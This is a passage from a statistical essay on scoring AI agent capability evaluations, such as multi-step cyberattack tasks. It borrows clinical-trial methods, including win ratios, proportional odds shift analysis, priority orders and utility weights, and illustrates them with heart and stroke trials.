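Under a stricter rule, one run would beat another only if it passed every checkpoint the other passed and at least one more. This works with two or three checkpoints, but with 27, about the average in *OSWorld 2.0*, almost no run would beat any other. If each run passed each checkpoint independently with probability one half, fewer than one pair in 1,000 would have a winner. To use the rule with that many checkpoints, the evaluator would first have to group them into a handful of meaningful states.

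Investigators in heart trials can't always find a definitive order of priority for outcomes. Mou, Hummel and Huang (2025) address this in *Integrating Prioritized and Non-Prioritized Structures in Win Statistics* by combining ranked outcomes with unranked ones.

### Runs with a broken environment

Some runs fail because a server crashes or a tool stops responding. The nearest parallel in a trial is a patient with a missing measurement. In EMPULSE, a trial of empagliflozin in 530 patients with acute heart failure, the lowest-priority outcome was a symptom questionnaire that some patients had not completed. Pocock and colleagues show that treating every comparison with a missing score as a tie would have raised the share of ties from about 6% to 19%. The planned analysis instead used multiple imputation, which fills in missing scores with plausible values.

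Repeating the run is usually a better option. Evaluators shouldn't discard broken runs without repeating them, because longer runs are more likely to break. If the environment has a 1% chance of crashing each hour, crashes will ruin about 10% of ten-hour runs and 1% of one-hour runs. Discarding those runs would remove some of a persistent agent's best results and almost none of the results of an agent that gives up early.

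The evaluator should write down in advance what makes a run invalid, and somebody who hasn't seen the score should apply the rule. A crash that the agent caused is part of its result. For any other crash, the evaluator can start a new run with a full budget and report how many runs they replaced for each agent. If a rerun is too expensive, the last milestone the agent reached before the crash gives a lower limit on what it would have achieved.

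### Strict priority as an unlimited weight

A ranked list avoids choosing numerical weights, but it doesn't avoid weighting. Suppose *c* is 1 for a completed run and 0 otherwise, *m* is the furthest of the first three milestones (0 to 3), and *h* is 0 for a lot of help, 1 for some and 2 for none. Ranking runs by completion, then milestone, then help gives exactly the same order as the score

12*c* + 3*m* + *h*

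A completed run gets at least 12 points from completion alone, and an unfinished run can get at most 11. If the evaluator graded help on 100 levels instead of three, the weights would have to rise to at least 400, 100 and 1, even if nobody's view of the importance of completion had changed.

If a higher tier is continuous, finite weights can't reproduce the order of priority, because no gain in a lower tier can make up for even the smallest loss in the higher one. When two patients are compared on time of death, the one who survives a day longer wins, even if that patient spent the previous year in hospital and the other spent it at home.

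Giving completion strict priority over the other outcomes is often defensible. If an attack does harm only when it is complete, a failed attack is no more dangerous than a successful one, however little it cost. Strict priority is much harder to defend for single steps. On AISI's 32-step network, it would rank a run that reached step 23 with constant human help above an unaided run that reached step 22.

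A finely measured top tier can also make the rest of the list irrelevant. FDA's *Use of the Win Ratio Method to Demonstrate Clinical Benefit* describes a trial of mavorixafor in 31 patients with WHIM syndrome, a rare immune disease that causes infections and often warts. The analysis compared each treated patient with each patient on placebo, first on infections and then on warts. Infections decided 237 of the 238 comparisons and the other was a tie, so warts decided none. The top tier also contained explicit weights, because its infection score was a sum of infections weighted by severity.

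Strict priority applies only within each comparison. When the evaluator adds up the results, a win on cost counts as much as a win on completion.

*Weighted Composite Endpoints Approach* (Barnhart, 2026) proposes explicit weights instead of a strict order of priority. Weights are harder to agree on, but they can express trade-offs that a strict order can't, such as the view that one more milestone is worth two hints but not three.

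### Margins

A *margin* is the minimum difference that counts as a win. In EMPULSE, one patient had to improve by at least 5 points more than the other on the symptom questionnaire to win, and a smaller difference was a tie. The usual reason for a margin is that a win should reflect a difference that matters to the patient. One objection is that ranking methods don't need a margin and that using one discards information.

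The EMPULSE investigators also tried margins of 2, 10 and 15 points and no margin at all, and the P-value hardly changed. Pocock and colleagues suspect that margins will make little difference in other trials, though they are generalizing from one.

Margins may matter more for agents because they can stop a trivial lead in steps from overriding all lower-priority outcomes. If runs within two steps of each other count as tied on steps, an unaided run that reached step 22 would beat a heavily assisted one that reached step 23.

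But margins can produce circular results. Suppose the list is steps and then cost, and a lead in steps counts only if it is at least three:

| Run | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | $10 |
| Y | 22 | $20 |
| Z | 24 | $30 |

X ties with Y on steps and beats it on cost. Y beats Z in the same way. But Z is four steps ahead of X, so Z beats X, and there is no best run.

Fixed bands, such as steps 17 to 24, avoid the circle because every run belongs to exactly one band. But they separate steps 16 and 17 while treating steps 17 and 24 as equal. I still expect bands to work better in most agent evaluations, provided their edges mark real changes in what the agent can do. Bands also turn the top tier back into an ordinal scale.

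Margins and bands apply to single runs, so they don't determine how much better one agent must be than another before the difference matters for a threshold.

### Who sets the order, and when

According to the FDA, the win ratio is appropriate when there is "clear consensus" on the order of the outcomes. Such consensus can be difficult to reach even in medicine. Among the heart failure trials that Redfors and colleagues list, CHART-1 ranked a quality-of-life questionnaire above a six-minute walking test, while ACTIVE ranked the walking test above a quality-of-life questionnaire.

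For agent tasks, the people who understand the harm and those who will act on the result should set the order together. On a cyberattack task, these are security experts who can judge whether a foothold is useful to an attacker, and the officials or managers responsible for the threshold. A developer testing its own model has a stake in the result, so it probably shouldn't set the order alone.

Whoever sets the order has to do so before seeing the results, because someone who has seen them can choose an order that makes the result look stronger. Ferreira and colleagues tried different orders on data from CORONA, a trial of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin. With the order death, stroke, heart attack and hospital stay for heart failure, the P-value was 0.044. Moving hospital stays up to second place changed it to 0.067. The estimated effect was almost the same (a win ratio of 1.09 against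 1.08), but only the first P-value is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the trials where treatment reduced cardiovascular deaths, ranking the other events from the largest treatment effect to the smallest gave a stronger result than the first-event analysis.

Investigators sometimes change their lists of outcomes during a trial. Those running ATTRibute-CM, a trial in a rare heart disease, changed theirs twice. In DAPA-MI, a trial of dapagliflozin after a heart attack, the investigators saw from blinded data (without knowing which patients had the drug) that there would be too few deaths and hospital stays, so they replaced the original endpoint with a seven-tier list that ended in weight loss. Blinding makes it harder to choose an order that favors the drug, but the order can still be a poor one. The new endpoint gave a highly significant result, mostly from weight loss, while the original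 endpoint showed no effect.

Evaluators can develop the order of priority on older models and freeze it before testing a new model. If the order is wrong, they can correct it and collect fresh runs, which costs much less than repeating a clinical trial.

### What regulators ask for

The main US guidance is FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Its warning about composites fits CLEAR well. If the components differ substantially in importance and the drug mostly affects the least important one, the combined result doesn't accurately describe the drug's benefit. FDA therefore wants investigators to examine and report every component.

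A breakdown by event type has to include events after the first. In RENAAL, a kidney disease trial, 52% of first events were a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and 29% were deaths. That 29% excludes patients who died after their creatinine had doubled, so FDA also recommends analyses that count all events of each type. The equivalent for agents is to report the share of runs that reached each milestone, alongside any combined result.

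FDA also says that investigators should not change the analysis plan after unmasking, when they learn who received which treatment. The mavorixafor case does not quite fit this rule. The company's planned analysis gave infections and warts equal weight and found no significant benefit. FDA then applied the win ratio, which was not the planned analysis, and found a significant benefit. But FDA had recommended that method during the design stage, and the company had consulted FDA when settling the ranking, so this was not simply a search for a better answer.

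The older European guidance, *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, then called EMEA), calls for a separate analysis of each component and evidence that the more important ones have not got worse. Investigators should also plan how large a harm the trial could rule out. For agents, the equivalent is to plan how large an increase in completion the trial could miss. An evaluator who sees no completions in 20 runs can rule out only completion rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence.

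EMEA also describes another use of rankings, in which investigators test whole outcomes in order and make no firm claims once a test fails. This would work poorly for agent evaluations if completion were tested first. When neither agent completes the task, that test fails, and the evaluator can't make a firm claim about progress. A prioritized composite would still use the milestones to compare them.

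European regulators have been reluctant to accept such composites as the main endpoint. Aguirre Dávila (2025), in *Hierarchical composite endpoints*, used AI to search letters of scientific advice to drug developers. Of 2,268 letters with a composite in the primary endpoint, five used the word "hierarchical" there and none mentioned the win ratio. Aguirre Dávila, who works at a German drug regulator but was giving personal views, reports that regulators are more willing to accept these methods as secondary or sensitivity analyses. One of their concerns is that the outcomes used to break ties matter less than those ranked above them.

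The presentation also quotes EMA's 2017 draft guideline, which keeps the requirement that the more important components should not get worse. Any claim about a single component also needs clear support from the data. EMEA gives the example of a trial whose endpoint is death or liver transplantation. If only a few patients die, the company can't claim that its drug reduces mortality, even if the combined result is good. Similarly, an evaluator whose agent wins on a list of completion, milestones and cost can't report that it completes more tasks unless the completion rates show it.

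## Comparing whole distributions of progress with ordinal shift analysis

*Ordinal shift analysis* compares two agents across all levels of the ordinal scale used to score their runs. Counting only how often each agent reaches one cut-off, such as completion, ignores any difference at the other levels. In medicine, the usual tool for ordinal shift analysis is the *proportional odds model*.

### One effect at every cut-off

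Suppose a task has four levels: no milestone (1), first milestone (2), second milestone (3) and completion (4). There are three cut-offs, because a run can reach level 2 or higher, level 3 or higher, or level 4. If Y is the level a run reaches, the model describes the reference agent by the natural logarithm of its odds at each cut-off *k*:

log [P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = αₖ

The three values of αₖ can fit any distribution of runs over the four levels, so there is no assumption here yet. For the new agent, the model adds the same number β at every cut-off:

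log [P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = αₖ + β

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves β for every *k*. The new agent's odds are therefore exp(β) times the reference agent's, both for reaching the first milestone and for completing the task. We call exp(β) the *common odds ratio*. The *proportional odds assumption* is that the same ratio holds at every cut-off.

Software fits the model by finding the values of αₖ and β that make the observed runs most likely. It calculates the probability of each level as a difference, so the probability that a run stops at level 2 is P(Y ≥ 2) − P(Y ≥ 3).

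Ordinal shift analysis doesn't assign points to the levels. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials* that merging levels doesn't affect the odds ratio when the proportional odds assumption holds. Merging levels can, however, change a mean partial score. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* (Long, Wiegers and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to picture the model, in which a continuous amount of progress underlies the levels and the new agent's distribution has the same shape as the old agent's but is shifted upward.

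Here are invented results for two agents with 60 runs each:

| Furthest level | Reference agent | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| No milestone | 24 | 15 |
| First milestone | 16 | 15 |
| Second milestone | 8 | 10 |
| Completion | 12 | 20 |

Adding up the runs at or above each cut-off gives three ordinary odds ratios:

| Cut-off | Reference agent | Agent C | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
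| First milestone or higher | 36 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 2.0 (0.92 to 4.4) |
| Second milestone or higher | 20 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 2.0 (0.96 to 4.2) |
| Completion | 12 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.0 (0.87 to 4.6) |
| All cut-offs together | | | 2.0 (1.04 to 3.8) |

At the first cut-off, for example, the odds are 3.0 for Agent C and 1.5 for the reference agent. The counts are artificially neat, so the common odds ratio is exactly 2. Each of the three separate intervals includes 1 (no difference), but the combined interval doesn't. Combining the comparisons improves precision only modestly because all three use the same runs.

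The model is closely related to the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of one agent with every run of the other. In this example there are 3,600 such pairs. Agent C gets further in 1,720 of them, the reference agent gets further in 960, and 920 are ties. If ties count as half, C's share is 60.6%, which statisticians call the *concordance probability*. Harrell (2020), in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal*, found by simulation that this probability is close to

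1 / (1 + exp(−β / 1.52))

even when the assumption fails. For Agent C, the formula gives 61.2%. In data on nausea in 219 cancer patients, where the assumption did fail, it gave 0.646 and the exact value was 0.647. Harrell (2022), in *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model*, reports near-perfect agreement in much larger simulations. So an evaluator who is happy with the Wilcoxon test has little reason to distrust the proportional odds model as a test, and the two will nearly always agree on whether one agent tends to get further.

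### The evidence from stroke trials

Stroke researchers have compared shift analysis with single cut-offs on a large scale, using the modified Rankin scale of disability and similar measures. One reason was that most large trials of acute stroke treatments had found no effect. Some of those results depended on the cut-off. For example, ECASS II, a trial of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, found no effect when it compared Rankin levels 0 and 1 with the rest, but a re-analysis that also counted level 2 as a good outcome found a benefit.

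Bath, Gray and colleagues (2007) collected 55 comparisons from 47 trials with 54,173 patients for *Can we improve the statistical analysis of stroke trials?*, a paper from the Optimising Analysis of Stroke Trials collaboration. They ran 16 statistical tests on each comparison and ranked the tests by how strong a result they gave. Tests that kept the ordered levels generally ranked higher. Ordinal logistic regression (the proportional odds model) found a significant effect in 25.9% of trials, compared with 9.3% for a chi-square test of excellent outcomes against all others.

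That gap probably overstates the usual benefit, because the 9.3% comes from one cut-off and others may suit a given trial better. Bath and colleagues also excluded neutral trials that belonged to neutral meta-analyses. That is reasonable for comparing how well tests detect real effects, but nobody knows for certain which effects in the remaining trials were real.

A simulation avoids this problem. Dijkland, Voormolen and colleagues (2018), in *Utility-Weighted Modified Rankin Scale as Primary Outcome in Stroke Trials*, generated 10,000 artificial trials of 500 patients with a true odds ratio of 1.65 at every cut-off. The proportional odds model detected the effect in 87% of them, while single cut-offs detected it in 71%, 62% or 35%, depending on the cut-off. With no true effect, every method gave about 5% false positives, as it should. However, the simulation suits the proportional odds model,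 which assumes the same odds ratio at every cut-off.

A single cut-off can do better than shift analysis if the effect is concentrated at that point on the scale. Broderick, Adeoye and Elm (2017), in *The Evolution of the Modified Rankin Scale and Its Use in Future Stroke Trials*, give THRACE and PROACT II as examples of trials where the biggest shift was at the chosen cut-off. An agent that has improved only at the last stage of an attack would produce the same pattern.

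Dijkland and colleagues' simulation used data from MR CLEAN, a good example of a shift analysis that worked. Berkhemer, Fransen and colleagues (2015) report the trial in *A Randomized Trial of Intraarterial Treatment for Acute Ischemic Stroke*. They randomly assigned 500 patients with a blocked artery in the brain either to usual care plus treatment inside the artery, mostly clot removal (233 patients), or to usual care alone (267 patients). After 90 days, the adjusted common odds ratio for a better Rankin level with treatment was 1.67 (95% interval 1.21 to 2.30). With treatment, 32.6% of patients could live independently, compared with 19.1% without it.

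The benefit in MR CLEAN varied across outcome levels. Dijkland and colleagues found odds ratios of 2.07 and 2.16 at the two cut-offs for good outcomes, while the trial showed no significant difference in deaths. A reader who applied the odds ratio of 1.67 to every level would underestimate the effect on independence and might expect an effect on survival that the trial didn't establish.

The benefit found in the SAINT I trial did not appear in a larger second trial. SAINT I randomly assigned 1,722 stroke patients to an infusion of NXY-059, a drug meant to protect brain cells, or to placebo. The shift analysis of 1,699 patients gave a common odds ratio of 1.20 (1.01 to 1.42), with a P-value of 0.038, but the drug made no significant difference on two other scales of neurological function and daily activities. The drug's makers needed a second trial, SAINT II, which used the same endpoint and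 enrolled 3,306 patients, of whom 3,195 entered the analysis. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.83 to 1.06), with no sign of benefit. The odds ratio for the two trials combined was 1.02.

According to the journal's account of SAINT II, the first result was most likely a chance false positive. This isn't a particular weakness of shift analysis, since any test at the 5% level will sometimes find an effect that doesn't exist. But a more powerful test makes it easier to get excited about small effects, and a result whose interval starts at 1.01 deserves a second experiment, which for an agent evaluation usually means more runs.

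### Gains at the bottom and losses at the top

Suppose Agent D is better than the reference agent at getting started but worse at finishing. Of its 60 runs, 12 reach no milestone, 24 stop at the first, 20 stop at the second and 4 complete the task.

| Cut-off | Reference agent | Agent D | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone or higher | 36 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 2.67 |
| Second milestone or higher | 20 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 1.33 |
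| Completion | 12 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0.29 |

The common odds ratio is about 1.5 in favor of Agent D, although D completes the task only a third as often. This result is not statistically significant with 60 runs per agent, but 600 runs per agent in the same proportions would give a P-value below 0.001. The evaluator would then have strong evidence that D is "better", even though completing the task may be the only outcome that does harm.

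The common odds ratio still involves weights, because it is a weighted average of the ratios at the separate cut-offs. The weights depend on how the runs are distributed, and nobody chooses them. A cut-off with nearly all the runs on one side, which on a hard task is usually completion, has little influence because it provides little information.

Something similar happened in RESCUEicp, a trial of surgery to remove part of the skull after a brain injury. Long and colleagues calculate a P-value of 0.0058 for the common odds ratio, which favored surgery because fewer patients died. But surgery also appeared to leave more patients in a vegetative state or with severe disability, and fewer made a good recovery. The common odds ratio can't show whether that is an improvement overall, because the answer depends on how one compares death with severe disability.

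Selman and colleagues simulated 162 scenarios, including some in which treatment affected only the chance of reaching the highest level. When those scenarios had many levels and a large effect, the model's 95% interval almost never contained the true odds ratio for the highest level. They consider the model acceptable on short scales even if the assumption fails, but this can't be right for a case like Agent D, where the model reverses the answer about completion with only four levels.

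#### Testing the assumption

Many trials plan to test whether the odds ratios differ and to use another method if they do. The *Statistical analysis plan for the randomized controlled trial Tenecteplase in Wake-up Ischaemic Stroke Trial*, for example, replaces the common odds ratio with a Wilcoxon-type odds ratio if the assumption of equal odds ratios fails a test.

Long and colleagues argue that this is a mistake if the aim is to test for any effect at all. If two treatments have identical effects, every odds ratio is 1, so the assumption holds and a test of "no difference" is valid without a check. Switching between tests can also do harm. In their simulation, choosing between the proportional odds model and a chi-square test based on a preliminary test raised the false positive rate from 5% to 8%. Switching to a Wilcoxon test is less of a problem, but it achieves little because that test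 is nearly the same as the proportional odds test.

A preliminary test also misses real violations, since researchers choose the size of a trial to detect the treatment effect, not differences in that effect between cut-offs. In MR CLEAN, with 500 patients, the test gave a P-value of 0.07, but Long and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the assumption holds. A review of COVID-19 trials, *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes in COVID-19 clinical trials is providing clinically interpretable treatment effects*, compared common odds ratios with the odds ratios for outcomes that matter to patients. For survival, the two differed by 16.8%. In the 11 analyses where investigators had checked the assumption and ruled out a violation, they differed by 27.5%. With 20 or 30 runs per agent, passing such a test is very weak evidence that the assumption holds.

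#### Letting the effect vary

*Partial proportional odds models* relax the assumption by giving some or all cut-offs their own effect:

log [P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = αₖ + β + γₖ

for the new agent, with γ₂ set to 0. An evaluator could let only completion differ and keep one odds ratio for the earlier milestones. This "constrained" version is more precise if the chosen pattern is right, and older models' runs could help in choosing it. If every cut-off has its own effect, the model has as many parameters as a comparison of two agents on one task can support, so it just reproduces the separate odds ratios. Selman and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches in simulations. On data from a real COVID-19 trial, the flexible model gave strange estimates where a level had few or no patients, and they recommend separate logistic regressions in that case.

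The concordance probability needs no assumption about the cut-offs. For Agent D it is 56%, which favors D, as the common odds ratio does. But as Long and colleagues point out, a single number can't represent an effect that goes in both directions. A chi-square test can detect such an effect (in RESCUEicp its P-value was 0.000036), but it doesn't show which agent is better.

Harrell replies that no model fits perfectly, and that the common odds ratio is still a reasonable average when the assumption fails. In practice, the alternative is often a single arbitrary cut-off, which ignores much more. This argument is convincing when the question is whether an agent generally gets further. But Harrell makes an exception for individual levels such as death, where the effect can run opposite to the average. Completion is like death in that it is at the end of the scale, is often rare, and is usually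 the outcome that matters most. An evaluator should therefore report completion rates separately, even if the assumption seems to hold for the rest of the scale.

### Utility weights

A rival approach gives every level a number and requires a justification for each number. The *utility-weighted* Rankin scale scores each level by how desirable it is to live in that state, from 1 for no symptoms to 0 for death, and investigators compare the two groups' average scores. This is mathematically the same as the weighted score that agent benchmarks already use, except that the weights come from research into what people prefer.

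The FDA accepted this measure as a primary outcome for DAWN, a trial of clot removal 6 to 24 hours after a stroke. Chaisinanunkul, Adeoye and colleagues (2015), in *Adopting a Patient-Centered Approach to Primary Outcome Analysis of Acute Stroke Trials*, derived the weights:

| Rankin level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (death) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

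The weights are averages of values from two earlier studies. In one, British stroke survivors filled in a quality-of-life questionnaire, and members of the public had valued the possible answers by "time trade-off", in which people say how much of their lifespan they would give up to be healthy. In the other, doctors and nurses made "person trade-offs", comparing the value of helping different numbers of people in different states. The two studies gave similar values, which is some reassurance. With these weights, moving a patient from level 5 to level 4 counts almost four times as much as moving one from level 1 to level 0.

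DAWN enrolled 206 patients. On a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 10, *Ischemic stroke with unknown onset of symptoms* lists average scores of 5.5 with clot removal and 3.4 without, and an adjusted difference of 2.0 (1.1 to 3.0). Utility weighting doesn't seem to reduce power much. In simulations by Dijkland and colleagues, it detected the effect in 85% of trials, compared with 87% for the proportional odds model.

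Critics object mainly to the weights. Dijkland and colleagues found that patients at the same level valued their lives very differently. At level 3, the average utility was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.27. Some patients at level 5 had values below zero, meaning worse than death, while the DAWN weights treat level 5 and death as equal. Broderick and colleagues list three sets of weights that put level 5 at −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Researchers are still producing new weights. In *Utility-weighted modified rankin scale scores in patients with ischemic stroke*, Irie, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) estimated a set from 1,452 patients in Japan.

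These differences usually don't change whether a trial's result is significant. Rebchuk, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Health Utility Weighting of the Modified Rankin Scale*, applied nine published sets of weights to 18 major stroke trials. All nine sets agreed on significance in 15 trials. They disagreed in the other three, including REVASCAT, a trial of clot removal that was positive with five sets and neutral with four.

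Agent evaluators have no patients who can rate each level from experience, but they could ask security experts how likely an attacker would be to finish the job after taking over from the agent at that level. These estimates would be rough, but easier to debate than weights that arise from the spread of the data.

Agent D shows how this would work. Let completion be worth 1, no milestone 0, and the first and second milestones *u* and *v*. Compared with the reference agent, D has 8 more runs at the first milestone, 12 more at the second and 8 fewer completions, so it scores higher only if

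2*u* + 3*v* > 2

With equal steps (*u* = 1/3, *v* = 2/3), D leads 0.42 to 0.38. If the experts put the milestones at 0.1 and 0.3, D trails 0.21 to 0.27. An evaluator can publish this condition and let readers apply their own values. Agent C is ahead at every cut-off, so it scores higher under any weights that increase with the level.

### Data for a shift analysis

Evaluators need to know the level each run reached to do an ordinal shift analysis. They usually can't reconstruct the distribution from a mean partial score and a completion rate. Publishing the number of runs at each level for each agent and task would be enough for a basic analysis and would take only a few more lines than the averages.

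They also need more runs than they often have. With results like those of Agent C and the reference agent, standard formulas give about 105 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a common odds ratio of 2. Comparing only completion would take about 170 runs per agent. AISI's comparison of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used ten runs of each model.

Even with enough runs overall, empty levels are a problem. When neither agent completes a task, the common odds ratio comes entirely from the earlier milestones, and applying it to completion is extrapolation. This would have applied to all the models in AISI's first study of its 32-step network. Evaluators can merge levels that have only a few runs with a neighboring level, as Long and colleagues did with some Rankin levels, but they should decide on the rule before they see the new agent's results. Merging completion with the level below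 it would hide the most important difference on the scale.

Finally, the evaluator should plot the results. Long and colleagues recommend either stacked bars showing the share of each group at every level or a plot of the odds ratio at each cut-off, with its interval, next to the common odds ratio. For Agent C, the three ratios would lie on a straight line. For Agent D, they would fall steadily and cross 1 before completion, which is a good reason not to use the common odds ratio as the headline result.

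## Comparing runs in pairs with the win ratio

Comparing every run of Agent C with every run of the reference agent gave 3,600 pairs, of which C won 1,720, lost 960 and tied 920. C's *win ratio* is its wins divided by its losses, or 1.79. The same procedure works when each run has several outcomes in order of priority, whereas the proportional odds model requires merging those outcomes into one scale first.

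The evaluator takes one run from each agent and compares the two runs tier by tier. The run that does better on the first tier where they differ wins, and the pair is a tie if the runs are equal on every tier.

Five runs from the discussion of outcome levels, P to T, make a small example. Suppose P, S and T come from Agent E, Q and R come from Agent F, and the tiers are completion, furthest milestone and less human help. The results for Agent E are:

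| | Q: completed, with help | R: milestone 3, no help |
|---|---|---|
| P: completed, no help | Win on help | Win on completion |
| S: milestone 3, no help | Loss on completion | Tie |
| T: milestone 2, no help | Loss on completion | Loss on milestone |

E wins two pairs, loses three and ties one, so its win ratio is 2/3, or 0.67. A fourth tier for cost would break the tie in F's favor, because S cost $200 and R cost $60.

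All the runs have to be on the same task (combining several tasks takes a further step) and have the same budget. In heart trials, by contrast, investigators follow some patients for longer than others, so they compare the timing of events in two patients only over the period when they were following both.

### Three uses of the same counts

The procedure comes from Finkelstein and Schoenfeld (1999), in *Combining mortality and longitudinal measures in clinical trials*. As Fandino, Dodd and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient statistical analysis of trial designs*, the test gives a treated patient 1 point for each control patient they beat and −1 for each one they lose to. Investigators convert the total, wins minus losses, into a P-value. The method extends the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test to more than one outcome, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

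Buyse's *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem* (2010) extended the comparisons to outcomes of any type. It also measured the size of the treatment effect as the share of pairs won minus the share lost. Buyse called this the "proportion in favor of treatment", and most statisticians now call it the *net benefit* or win difference. *The win ratio* (Pocock, Ariti and colleagues, 2012) divided the wins by the losses instead. According to *The Win Odds* (Song, Verbeeck and colleagues), the FDA approved tafamidis, a drug for a rare heart disease, in 2019 based on a trial whose main analysis used the win ratio.

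Pocock, Ariti and colleagues originally wanted to match each treated patient with one control patient at similar risk, and to compare all possible pairs only if matching was impractical. Comparing all pairs has since become the usual method, because good matches are hard to define and patients without a match drop out of the analysis.

Matching is even less useful in most agent evaluations. Two runs on an identical task have no risk profiles to match, so pairing them one to one would be arbitrary. With AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview (6 completions in 10 runs) and GPT-5.5 (3 in 10), ten arbitrary pairs could give Mythos Preview anything from 6 wins and 3 losses to 3 wins and no losses. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) warns that different pairings can lead to different treatment recommendations. Comparing all 100 pairs always gives 42 wins, 12 losses and 46 ties, for a win ratio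 of 3.5. This matches the odds ratio calculated earlier because the two are always equal for a single yes/no outcome. Matching makes more sense if the evaluator varies the details of the task and gives both agents the same variants.

The win ratio can also replace the common odds ratio on an ordinal scale. SOS-AMI, a trial of a drug that patients self-inject when they suspect another heart attack, uses a six-level scale. According to Pocock and colleagues, regulators encouraged the win ratio because the common odds ratio assumes the same effect at all five cut-offs. The win ratio doesn't assume this, but it still reduces the whole scale to a single number. For example, Agent D has a win ratio of 1.36 against the reference agent even though it completes the task only a third as often.

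### The 94,224 pairs in COAPT

COAPT tested MitraClip, a device that repairs a leaking heart valve, in patients with heart failure. The trial randomly assigned 302 patients to the device and 312 to medical therapy alone. Its main analysis counted hospital stays for heart failure. Pocock and colleagues later re-analyzed the data with time to death as the first tier and time to the first of these stays as the second.

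With 302 patients in one group and 312 in the other, there are 94,224 pairs:

| Tier | Pairs compared | Device wins | Device losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 94,224 | 27,060 | 18,532 | 48,632 |
| Hospital stay for heart failure | 48,632 | 15,270 | 7,745 | 25,617 |
| Both tiers | 94,224 | 42,330 | 26,277 | 25,617 |

The win and loss counts come from Haque's slides, *From Composite Outcomes to Win Ratio*. Haque attributes them to a different trial, EMPHASIS-HF, but the group sizes and the result match COAPT. Haque also lists 23,015 final ties, but that is the number of pairs decided by hospital stays.

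The win ratio is 42,330 / 26,277, or 1.61, with a 95% interval of 1.29 to 2.04. In a pair with a winner, the odds that the patient with the device won are 1.61 to 1, a probability of 62%. As in EMPEROR-Preserved, an analysis of first events would have left out many of the deaths, in this case 124 of 201.

The win ratio within each tier is 1.46 for death and 1.97 for hospital stays. The device did relatively better on hospital stays, but they contribute 8.0 percentage points of the 17.0-point net benefit, compared with 9.0 from deaths, because deaths had already decided almost half of the pairs.

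*Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (2026) points out that a tier's influence depends on how often pairs tie on the tiers above it, as well as on its place in the order. A cost tier could therefore decide most pairs on a task where both agents always get stuck at the same milestone, but almost none on a task where their progress varies a lot. Publishing the wins and losses for every tier, as in the table above, shows readers which case applies.

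### Reading the three measures together

If *W*, *L* and *T* are the shares of pairs won, lost and tied, the three common measures are:

- win ratio = *W* / *L*
- net benefit = *W* − *L*
- win odds = (*W* + *T*/2) / (*L* + *T*/2)

They can give very different impressions of a treatment. PARTNER tested replacement heart valves inserted through a catheter in patients who were not suitable for surgery. Many of these patients died or returned to hospital, so few pairs tied. In EMPEROR-Preserved, which tested empagliflozin for heart failure, most patients in both groups had neither event, so ties were common.

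| Trial | Ties | Win ratio | Net benefit (points) | Win odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | 11.7% | 1.87 | 26.8 | 1.73 |
| COAPT | 27.2% | 1.61 | 17.0 | 1.41 |
| EMPEROR-Preserved | 75.6% | 1.25 | 1.9 (or 2.7) | 1.04 (or 1.06) |

There are two values for EMPEROR-Preserved because the published figures are inconsistent. Pocock and colleagues give a net benefit of 1.9 points, but it should follow from the other two figures:

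net benefit = (win ratio − 1) / (win ratio + 1) × (1 − *T*)

A win ratio of 1.25 with 75.6% ties gives a net benefit of 2.7 points. Whichever figure is wrong, the drug won only two or three more pairs in every hundred than it lost, while the valve in PARTNER won about 27 more. Someone who saw only the two win ratios, 1.25 and 1.87, would probably not guess that the valve's net benefit is about 10 to 14 times the drug's.

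The net benefit can also mislead on its own. An agent that wins 51% of pairs and loses 49% has a net benefit of 2 percentage points, and so does an agent that wins 2%, loses none and ties the rest. The first agent is hardly distinguishable from its rival, but the second occasionally does something its rival never does, which might be what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities is looking for.

### The dispute over win odds

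Pocock and colleagues recommend reporting the win ratio and the net benefit together, and advise against win odds. They note that win odds move closer to 1 as ties become more common, and feel the measure "lacks insight".

Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, prefer win odds in most cases because they think the win ratio exaggerates the effect by ignoring ties. In TRILUMINATE, a trial of another heart valve repair, 38% of pairs tied, and the win ratio was 1.48 while the win odds were 1.28. In PARADISE-MI, a drug trial in heart attack patients, 71% of pairs tied, and the win ratio was 1.17 while the win odds were 1.05. Song and colleagues cite a related argument by Brunner, Vandemeulebroecke and Mütze, who argue that the measure should count ties because they are evidence that two treatments are similar. They also found cases where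 more ties raised the win ratio but left the win odds unchanged.

A win ratio can rise simply because the evaluator used a coarser scale. When the evaluator compares agent C's runs using all four levels, C's win ratio is 1.79, its net benefit is 21 points and its win odds are 1.54. If the evaluator ignores the milestones and compares the same runs only on completion, ties increase from 26% to 60% of pairs. The win ratio rises to 2.0, while the net benefit falls to 13 points and the win odds fall to 1.31.

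It seems too strong to call the win ratio an overestimate, though, since it correctly describes the pairs that have a winner. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because win odds can be calculated from the net benefit alone:

win odds = (1 + net benefit) / (1 − net benefit)

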